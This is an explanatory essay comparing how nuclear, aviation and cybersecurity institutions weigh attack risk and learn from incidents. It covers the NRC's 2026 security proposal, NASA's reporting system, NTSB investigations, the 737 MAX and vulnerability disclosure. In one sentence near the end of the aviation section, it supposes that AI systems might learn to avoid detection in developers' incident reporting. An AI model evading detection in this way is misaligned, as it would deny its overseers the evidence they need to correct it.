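The IAEA's report says the acceptable risk is presumptively the same whether an accident or an attack causes the release. The moral case is that a family forced from its home by radiation suffers the same loss either way, and that money spent on reducing the smaller risk would do more good if spent on the larger.

The statement is much harder to defend as a description of practice. The invented plant above would suffer 13 successful attacks in 100,000 years, slightly more than the core damage benchmark allows for accidents. If stronger attacks were ten times rarer, the figure would be about 6, which is within the benchmark. No operator can show which attack rate is correct, so nobody can check whether operators accept equal risks from accidents and attacks.

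A government also has reasons to want a lower risk from attacks than from accidents. The IAEA's report itself notes that an attack on a nuclear plant might cause particular fear, and that news of one malicious act may encourage others, which news of an accident doesn't do. But a company can't maintain an army, and a country may have to tolerate a risk from military attack that it would never accept from corrosion.

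The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety rules require "reasonable assurance" of protection, while its security rules have required "high assurance". In 2016 the commissioners decided that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that staff should not apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Neither phrase has a probability attached, so the decision did not specify how much risk may remain.

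### Does aviation security cost too much?

If the acceptable risk were the same, a government should be willing to pay about as much to save a passenger from a hijacker as from a faulty engine. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller checked this in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008). They assumed that, without the new measures, an attack like that of 11 September would happen about once every ten years, killing 300 people a year on average. They estimated how much each measure reduced these deaths.

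| Measure | Yearly cost | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 5 | $180 million |

American regulators normally accept safety measures that cost between $1 million and $10 million per life saved. Hardened cockpit doors easily meet this standard, but air marshals cost far too much to meet it.

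One objection is that the estimates of lives saved are judgements, because there have been too few hijackings to measure the real number. Another is that deterrence is hard to count, because a hijacker who stays at home in case there might be a marshal on board leaves no record. A third is that counting only deaths ignores the economic damage, which in 2001 was enormous.

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), Stewart and Mueller counted economic losses and calculated how often attacks would have to happen for a security measure to pay for itself, rather than assuming an attack rate. A second barrier in front of the cockpit would pay for itself if there were one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals would do so only if there were more than two a year.

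This removes the need to guess the attack rate but still requires estimating how well each measure works. It also doesn't account for Brown and Cox's point that attackers react to defences. Hijackings might become more common if the marshals disappeared. Attackers might equally respond to marshals by switching from aircraft to trains, in which case the marshals would save fewer lives than they seem to. The ranking of the two measures is more reliable than the verdict on either, because the 2008 estimates differ by a factor of 225 and only very large errors in opposite directions would reverse the order.

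### The NRC's proposed security rule of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and make its security rules for reactors less burdensome and "responsive to credible risks". The agency's security proposal, released on 23 June 2026, would keep the design basis threat as the standard for power reactors but change what their guards must prevent (NRC, 2026).

At present, a reactor's security programme must protect against significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent any release of radioactive material that exceeds reference doses taken from the NRC's safety rules for reactor design and siting. For most reactors, the reference dose is 25 rem to a person at the site boundary over two hours. The proposal would change the test of whether a plant has adequate protection against radiological sabotage, but keep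 the legal definition of the term, which covers any deliberate act that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation.

The new test would use "target sets". Each is a smallest combination of equipment, structures and operator actions whose loss would probably cause a release above the reference dose, much like a minimal cut set in a fault tree. A target set is "achievable" if the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy it, staff couldn't then prevent the release in time, and the release would follow irreversibly. A plant with no achievable target sets, even without guards, alarms or operator action, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule, but would still have to meet other requirements, such as those on cybersecurity. The NRC expects the alternatives to suit mainly new designs with security built in.

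Several other changes would affect existing plants as well:

- The minimum of ten armed responders would go, and each plant would work out how many it needs.
- A plant could rely partly or wholly on the police or other responders from outside. Relying on them wholly would require the NRC's approval in advance.
- "Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance" throughout.
- Some stores of spent fuel in dry casks, away from an operating reactor's protected area, would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat.

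The NRC also asked the public whether it should drop the term "vital areas" for power reactors. Plants that comply with today's rules could keep their present arrangements.

The agency estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Part of this comes from changes to drug testing and other matters unrelated to guards. The summary of the analysis includes no estimate of any change in the risk of a successful attack. This is consistent with how the design basis threat has always worked, but it makes it hard to judge whether the savings are worth it. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new rule would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security".

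The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, disagrees. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, said in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the only aim was to save reactor owners money. He argued that local police have other priorities, might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. He also objected that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that caused severe damage and a larger radioactive release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where much of a reactor core melted.

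Lyman is right about what the text would permit. The highest dose anyone near Three Mile Island could have received was about 0.1 rem, far below the 25 rem in the siting rules, so an attack could melt a core and still not count as a failure of security. The NRC replies in effect that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, but the proposal would also let operators comply by keeping doses below the limit. The point about police response depends on the site, and the requirement for prior approval covers only plants without their own armed responders.

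UCS welcomed one provision, which strengthens protection against theft of certain fuels. These include a more highly enriched uranium that many small experimental reactors would use and that could help terrorists build a weapon.

The NRC originally asked for comments by 27 July, and on 17 July it released the notice *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The NRC had earlier planned to publish the final rule on 23 November 2026. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, shows no final rule yet and appears to give 12 January 2027 as the expected date.

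## How does aviation learn from accidents and errors?

Airlines learn mostly from events in which nobody is hurt. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes, computers search flight records for unusual readings, and independent investigators publish what they find after a crash. All of this depends on people sharing information that could embarrass them, so aviation authorities promise not to punish most honest mistakes.

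On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance as they approached Dulles airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident.

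The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the space agency NASA has run it since it opened in 1976. The FAA realised that pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

### One pilot's mistake

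Suppose a captain misreads a chart and starts descending too early over high ground. She notices, climbs and lands safely. She then fills in a NASA form explaining what she did and how the chart misled her.

An analyst at NASA reads the report and removes anything that could identify the pilot. NASA sends her back the strip of the form with her name on it, as proof that she filed the report. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, probably the FAA office responsible for the chart. NASA can't order a change, but the office may redraw the line if it finds that other crews have misread it too. The anonymous report may also go into a public database, where pilots at other airlines can read it.

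If the FAA also spots the early descent on radar and finds that she broke a rule, the strip protects her from a fine or a suspension, though the finding stays on her record. This protection applies only if she sent the report within ten days and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. It doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

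The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA. The monthly average rose to about 11,000 in 2025 (AIN, 2025). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts. Over fifty years, NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280.

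These reports are good evidence of what can go wrong, but their totals are a poor measure of how often it does, and so of how dangerous flying is. AIN also covered a separate reporting scheme for charter operators, in which reports of rule violations had fallen. The organisation behind it cautioned that employees might just be reporting less. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake the FAA might discover than one it never would, because a report brings protection.

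Some reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System have led to lasting changes. NASA credits the system with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. The system also helped change the second pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", because the old term suggested that this pilot had nothing to do. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents such changes have prevented.

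### Investigation without blame

After a crash, investigators follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) notes that ICAO asks for a final report within twelve months where possible.

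In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can therefore criticise it. The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains how the law separates the board's work from blame. Its investigations have "no adverse parties", and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. These rules limit how others can use the findings, but the board can still identify failures. Its statement of probable cause for the 2025 collision near Washington listed several by the FAA.

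The board puts most of its evidence, including interviews and technical studies, in a public docket. It held three days of hearings on the Washington collision. At the board's public meeting in January 2026, its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), explained that the members and staff were discussing the draft report together for the first time.

Manufacturers, airlines and unions can join an investigation as "parties". Investigators need their expertise, because few people outside Boeing, for example, know how a Boeing flight computer behaves. But a company that may soon face lawsuits has reasons to steer the inquiry towards somebody else's mistake. The NTSB tries to limit this risk by admitting technical staff but excluding lawyers and insurers. Parties help gather facts and can propose conclusions, but the board writes the analysis itself.

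The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, and the FAA has to answer them but may decline. After two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require better traffic displays on such flights in busy areas. These displays show the positions that other aircraft broadcast and warn the pilot aloud. According to Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate. The Washington collision happened two months later. The recommendation covered tour operators, so accepting it would not have put a display in the airliner involved, but the board had long pressed for the technology near airports too.

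A regulator has to consider costs that an investigator can ignore, and an investigation board that could write rules would soon have to defend its own rules when they failed. The drawback of separating the two roles is that the regulator can take years to act on a good recommendation.

### Just culture and European law

Just culture requires someone to decide which mistakes are honest. Suppose three mechanics each leave a panel loose. The first was interrupted and forgot it. The second skipped the final check because everyone on his shift skips it. The third knew the panel was loose but signed the form anyway to get home early. The first needs a better checklist, and the third deserves discipline. The second case is harder because punishing him would not change the shift's habits. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the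 same thing. If so, blaming the individual probably won't fix the problem.

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation staff to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their organisation then normally has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. The American system is voluntary. The EU regulation forbids employers to punish staff on the basis of reports, except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. It also bars governments from starting proceedings over unintended breaches that they know about only through a report. However, national criminal law still applies, so pilots in some countries may be unsure how a prosecutor would use their reports.

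Removing the fear of punishment isn't always enough to get pilots to report hazards. Homendy's testimony describes the US Army helicopter units around Washington as largely non-punitive, with pilots who felt comfortable raising concerns. Yet the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Pilots in general also fail to report because the form takes effort or they doubt that anything will change.

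### What can the Commercial Aviation Safety Team claim?

Pilots can't report what they didn't notice, so airlines also download data from their aircraft and use software to flag events such as a steep descent close to the ground. One airline may see a particular event only twice a year and dismiss it, but a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools this data from many airlines, with pilots' names removed. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the example of cockpit terrain warnings that sounded when there was no danger. The pooled data revealed the pattern, and the number of false warnings then fell.

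The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides what to do about such findings. In 1997, two national commissions recommended that the United States cut its aviation accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. CAST brought together the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and the pilots' and controllers' unions. According to CAST, its members agree on measures by consensus and adopt them voluntarily. They began by studying past accidents to find the causes that had killed the most people and the measures most likely to remove them.

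The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA and SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* both attribute this to CAST's work. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, more carefully credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Flight Safety Foundation (2007) put the fall at 73 per cent, short of the target. Airline crashes are so rare that adding or dropping a single bad year can change the figure by several points.

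Nobody knows what would have happened without CAST, because there was no comparison group. Flying had been getting safer for decades. If the risk would have fallen by 7 per cent a year anyway (an invented rate), it would have dropped from 100 to 48 over the ten years. CAST could then be credited with the fall from 48 to 17, which is a large effect but well under half of the total. The commissions also followed an unusually bad year, 1996, when two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. Better years tend to follow such a year even if nothing is done.

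Credit for some measures is also shared. CAST promoted improved terrain warning systems, which probably saved many lives, but the FAA also required them by regulation. The evidence supports a substantial contribution from CAST, but not a numerical estimate of it.

The record since then is very good. In its review of 2024, the airlines' trade body IATA counted seven fatal accidents worldwide in 40.6 million flights, or about one in six million. Private and other non-airline flying in the US is far more dangerous. GAJSC (2025), a joint government and industry safety group, reports 0.60 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2025 fiscal year up to mid-August. CAST's next goal was to halve the airline risk again between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025, 67 people died near Washington in the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

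### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened while this system of reports, data and investigators was in place. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor showed it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. The design rules do not allow designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, but Boeing had rated this failure as less serious because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

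The FAA also lacked information. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it more powerful. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.) Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2017, Boeing engineers also found that the warning for when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft, but the company didn't tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

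On 28 October 2018, the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed down during a flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. In the aircraft's log they mentioned instruments that disagreed, but not that they had needed to switch off the motor. A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning, and all 189 people on board died. The previous crew had known something that would have been a useful warning, as another airline had before the 1974 accident at Dulles.

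After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing and the FAA told pilots within days how to respond if the same fault occurred. An FAA analysis in December estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the estimate became public only a year later. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

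More reporting by pilots would probably not have prevented the first crash, because pilots couldn't describe a fault in software they didn't know existed. The people who knew about the software worked for a company that wanted safe aircraft but also wanted to avoid expensive training.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was on Route 4, which follows the east bank of the river and passes under the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter above the bank was about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and closer if it strayed over the water. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

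Controllers kept such traffic apart mainly by "visual separation", in which a pilot who reported seeing the other aircraft could take responsibility for avoiding it. That night the helicopter crew twice said they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they were unaware of the impending collision. The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners and had twelve aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the impact. The crew did not receive all of his instruction to pass behind the jet because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as he spoke.

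Evidence of the danger had accumulated for years. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) and Homendy's testimony give these figures, which cover slightly different periods.

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by airline pilots | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft | Instructions to climb or descend to avoid other traffic | 15 a month |
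| FAA radar records, Routes 1 and 4 | Helicopter and airplane within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
| FAA automatic risk system | Helicopter and airplane within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

The last row adds up to 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, when the airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. The aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically in 85 of these encounters. Many of the others were probably routine, with the pilots watching each other's aircraft in clear weather.

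The FAA's automatic system also produced 874 reports of possible risk in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them and classed none as a near midair collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but visual separation allowed aircraft to pass very close legally. Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the board that the FAA had mostly looked at events one at a time and that "the pattern was missed", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

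Other organisations had even less data. The airline, PSA, had no access to the FAA's proximity data. The Army hadn't asked for any and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know that 49 per cent of helicopters on Route 4 went above the height limit at least once. Helicopter crews were largely unaware that they had set off warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

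The FAA had some excuse for missing the warning. Warnings are easier to pick out after a crash, and the agency had no agreed definition of a close encounter, so a manager couldn't easily tell whether 390 a month was unusual. Even after the accident, the first counts conflicted with later ones. But controllers at the tower had already identified this location as a danger. They formed a working group after a near miss there in 2013 and repeatedly proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't adopt the idea. The agency also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" was a term for ground traffic. It also couldn't produce any record of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

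The evidence is mixed on whether fear discouraged reporting. Controllers said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, which received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023. But some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one specialist would talk to investigators only after she had retired. She described harassment for resisting unsafe practices, and said that nobody reported some events even though the rules required it. Fear may have prevented some reports, but the FAA already had enough to act on.

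The NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The statement of probable cause in its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the position of the route and the FAA's failure to review it or act on earlier warnings, before citing the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear. The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. In January 2026 it issued a rule permanently barring non-essential helicopter flights from certain areas near the airport, particularly when runway 33 is in use, according to FLYING's *FAA Restricts Helicopters, Powered Lift Aircraft Around Washington National*.

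The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position. Military aircraft may leave the broadcast off on sensitive flights, and the Department of War had classed this training flight's route as sensitive. The NTSB concluded that the lack of a broadcast didn't contribute to the accident, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive one. It still asked the armed services to let crews switch the broadcast on in flight.

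### What the method needs

Aviation has thousands of small errors for every crash, so analysts can find a dangerous chart before it leads to a death. An organisation whose failures are rare, or whose first serious failure is a catastrophe, has much less evidence to learn from. There were many small events in Washington, but the people reviewing them treated each one that caused no harm as a success.

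The method also depends on reporters wanting the same outcome as the people who read their reports. Pilots have an unusually strong reason to report a hazard honestly, because they will probably be on board when it recurs. Boeing's interests in the 737 MAX were more divided, and a saboteur, who wants the opposite outcome, will report nothing.

Finally, learning from accidents depends on their causes not adapting to the remedy. After an airliner hit a mountain near Dulles in 1974, a clearer procedure protected every later flight because the hazard did not change. Conditions in aviation do drift, as they did at Washington when traffic grew and controllers increasingly relied on visual separation, but nobody was studying the FAA's precautions in order to defeat them. An equivalent of the NTSB for cyberattacks would lack this advantage because attackers adapt, and incident reporting by AI developers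 may lack it too if their systems can learn to avoid detection.

The board's recommendation that the FAA publish a database showing where aircraft come too close to each other depends on all of this. Pilots and airlines could use the database to avoid the worst places, and other aircraft would not change course to exploit it.

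## How do defenders learn from attacks without helping the next attacker?

Defenders control who hears about a weakness and when. Software makers usually publish a flaw once a fix is ready, many industries exchange warnings in closed groups, and nuclear plants tell only people who need to know. Tighter control gives attackers less information, but it also means fewer defenders learn about the weakness.

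According to the IAEA's 2010 report on the interface between safety and security, plants should share safety experience widely but share security information only with people who need to know it. Secrecy can also deter attacks, since someone who can't plan an attack may not attempt one.

The rules that safety information should be shared and security information protected both have exceptions. An operator may have to release some general information about security to keep the public informed. It may also have to withhold safety information, such as a detailed probabilistic assessment that shows a path to serious damage. Suppose a forklift hits an electrical cabinet and both of a plant's cooling pumps lose power. Other plants should check whether they have the same layout, but warning them could also reveal to a saboteur that one cabinet can stop both pumps. The IAEA accepts that operators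 may need to control information in such a case, but it gives no test for how much to withhold.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Software makers face this problem constantly, because one flaw can exist on millions of computers. Their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds that a web server will run any command hidden in an overlong password, for example, tells the server's maker privately and publishes the weakness after it is fixed or a deadline passes.

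1. She reports the flaw privately to the maker, with instructions for reproducing it. If the maker doesn't answer, or several makers use the same code, she can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University for help.
2. The maker confirms the flaw. The maker or another authorised body gives it a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. The entry has no details yet.
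3. The maker writes and tests a fix while the researcher keeps quiet.
4. If the maker misses the deadline, she can publish anyway. CERT normally allows 45 days, and Google's research team Project Zero allows 90.
5. The maker releases the fix with a public notice, and the details go into the catalogue. Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before explaining a flaw that the maker fixed on time, so that users can install the fix.

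The catalogue depends on funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the contract to run it nearly lapsed in April 2025. By August 2026, Congress was considering a proposal to formalise the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials warned rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt.

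### Why a fix can help attackers

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines the maker changed and work out what was wrong with them. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues automated part of this with software that produced working attacks on five Microsoft programs from the fixes alone, often within minutes. Anyone who hasn't installed a fix may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

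Open-source developers face a further difficulty because outsiders can often watch them write the fix. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to keep records. By 9 December, code for attacking the flaw (known as Log4Shell) was public. The volunteers who maintained Log4j released a fixed version within about a day, but many companies didn't know which of their systems contained it.

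Demonstration code can also do harm long after a fix is available. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield reported a flaw in Microsoft's database software. After Microsoft fixed it, he used code to show how an attack would work. Somebody adapted that code into the Slammer worm, which spread around the world in minutes in January 2003. Owners who had not installed the six-month-old fix suffered most.

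### The argument over full disclosure

In the early 1990s software makers often ignored private reports of security flaws, and researchers had little way to pressure them. Some researchers began posting complete descriptions of flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. This practice became known as full disclosure. Supporters argued that it shamed makers into acting and let users protect themselves from attackers who might already know about the flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" and argued that published attack instructions had helped the people who wrote that year's worms.

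Whether it is better to publish a fix or stay silent depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 companies run a faulty program, and one gang knows about the flaw and breaks into 10 of them a week. If the program's maker says nothing for a year, the gang will break in 520 times. If the maker publishes a fix, more gangs learn of the flaw, and together they break into 1 per cent of the unprotected companies each week. But half of the remaining companies install the fix each week, so the weekly number of break-ins falls from 100 to 50 to 25, and the total is about 200, which is clearly better. If no attacker had known about the flaw, publishing would still have led to about 200 break-ins, while silence would have led to none until somebody else found the flaw.

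Researchers disagree about how soon someone else will find a flaw that has already been discovered. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders find 5.7 per cent of secret flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated 15 to 20 per cent in *Taking Stock* (2017). RAND studied a private stockpile of flaws that their owners hoped to keep using, and these may have been harder to find than the flaws in ordinary browsers and phones that the other study counted.

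There is better evidence that publicity makes companies act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

Security researchers and software makers settled on a compromise: the maker gets time to write a fix, and the researcher can still publish if the maker does nothing. This depends on the maker being able to fix the problem in weeks. A nuclear plant may need years to replace a weak wall, so a 90-day deadline for publishing would mostly help attackers.

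### Closed groups and restricted information

Where fixes are slow, companies often warn one another privately. American banks set up a centre for this in 1999, and airlines, power companies and others have similar ones. Members label each warning to show who may see it, from only the named recipients to the general public. A bank that receives a criminal's internet address can block it without learning which other bank was attacked.

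Companies also worry that sharing will lead to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected those that shared threat information with the government, but it expired on 1 October 2025. In November Congress restored it only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*.

American transport law has a category called "sensitive security information", which includes screening procedures and assessments of weaknesses. This information is unclassified, but airlines and airports may show it only to people with a need to know.

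The case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal, shows how this can go wrong. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned marshals of a new hijacking plot and then cancelled their overnight missions, apparently to save on hotels. MacLean complained internally without success and then told a reporter, revealing information a hijacker could have used. The TSA restored the missions within a day of the story appearing. It later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not a valid reason to deny him whistleblower protection.

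Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade managers that a threat exists. Dewey, Hobbs and colleagues argue in *Reconceptualising Nuclear Security as a Business Enabler* (2020) that few publicised incidents and little sharing of near misses encourage complacency in the nuclear industry. They cite the Belgian reactor Doel 4, where somebody deliberately drained the oil from a turbine in 2014. Repairs cost €30 million, and the operator lost about €160 million in income. A manager who has heard of this case may find it easier to justify spending on security.

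### B.5.b and the Fukushima accident

In February 2002, the NRC ordered American nuclear power plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, such as those an airliner crash could cause. Section B.5.b of the order required operators to have ways to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool even if a large part of the plant was lost. Operators bought portable pumps and planned how to run equipment without normal power. The NRC treated these as security measures and withheld the details from the public, although the pumps would be just as useful after a flood.

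The NRC told its Japanese counterpart, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, about the measures, but the agency didn't pass them on to plant operators. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's independent commission on Fukushima concluded that the accident might have been preventable if the agency had passed the measures on and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had adopted them.

That conclusion assumes that the American measures would have helped at Fukushima and that TEPCO would have adopted them, and neither is certain. Workers there had to improvise with fire engines and car batteries, so equipment bought for the purpose would probably have helped, provided the tsunami hadn't washed it away. But TEPCO might have ignored the measures, as its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, and it hadn't built defences against one. The details could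 also have been kept from the public without being kept from operators. American operators had received them in confidence, and the Japanese regulator could have shared them with Japanese operators in the same way.

### Why nuclear peer reviews are confidential

Some safety information is secret even though no attacker wants it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Visiting teams, which include staff from other plants, watch people work and grade what they find. INPO reports the results to the company's managers but not to the public.

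INPO also gave reports on significant events to the NRC, on condition that the agency didn't publish them. A campaign group sued to obtain the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. The court was concerned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released it.

Aviation's reporting system solves a similar problem by removing names. That wouldn't work for an inspection of a whole plant, because anyone in the industry would recognise the plant. Confidentiality probably makes these inspections more candid, but people living near a plant can't check whether its owner acted on bad findings. They have to rely on the NRC, whose own inspection reports on safety are mostly public.

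### Copying aviation's method in computer security

The obvious practice for defenders to copy from safety culture is near-miss reporting. Suppose a thief steals an accountant's password but can't log in because the system also requires a code from her phone. Her company has lost nothing and may tell nobody. If ten companies reported similar attempts, an analyst might discover that all ten passwords came from one payroll supplier.

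*That Was Close!* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system for reporting near misses, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots. Reporting would be voluntary, and companies that reported would get some legal protection. The system's operators would have to decide what counts as a near miss, since a large company may block thousands of crude attacks a day. They would also have to decide what to publish, because attackers who read that one defence failed and another held would know which defence they still had to beat.

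In *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a Harvard study based on workshops with experts, Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) said investigators should establish facts separately from fault and share their findings as widely as possible. They doubted that companies would cooperate fully unless forced to, so they thought an investigation board would probably need the power to demand evidence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in May 2021, had no such power. Its members came from both government and industry, which brought in expertise, but some worked for competitors of the companies under review. The board completed three reviews, which covered Log4Shell, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange email service, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

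The Microsoft review, published in April 2024, was the most critical. Hackers linked to China had obtained a digital key, which Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also criticised the company for taking months to correct a mistaken public explanation of the theft. Microsoft accepted the findings and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

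Publishing these details probably gave attackers little help, because Microsoft had already cancelled the stolen key and nobody could use it to repeat the attack. Other companies could still learn to replace old keys regularly. Publishing a weakness that companies had not yet fixed would have been a harder decision.

### The board's dismissal and possible successors

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including the review board. In a memo, the acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies.

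A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) said the removals had significantly affected this investigation. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the investigation was still at an early stage and that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch. Bellovin, in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), called the dismissals dangerous and purely political.

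Republican leaders defended the dismissals. Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said the new administration should be able to decide whether a board was the best way to examine break-ins. That is a fair question for a new government, but it doesn't explain why the government had to stop an investigation first. The board was easy to empty because it was based on an executive order, whereas Congress created aviation's investigators by law.

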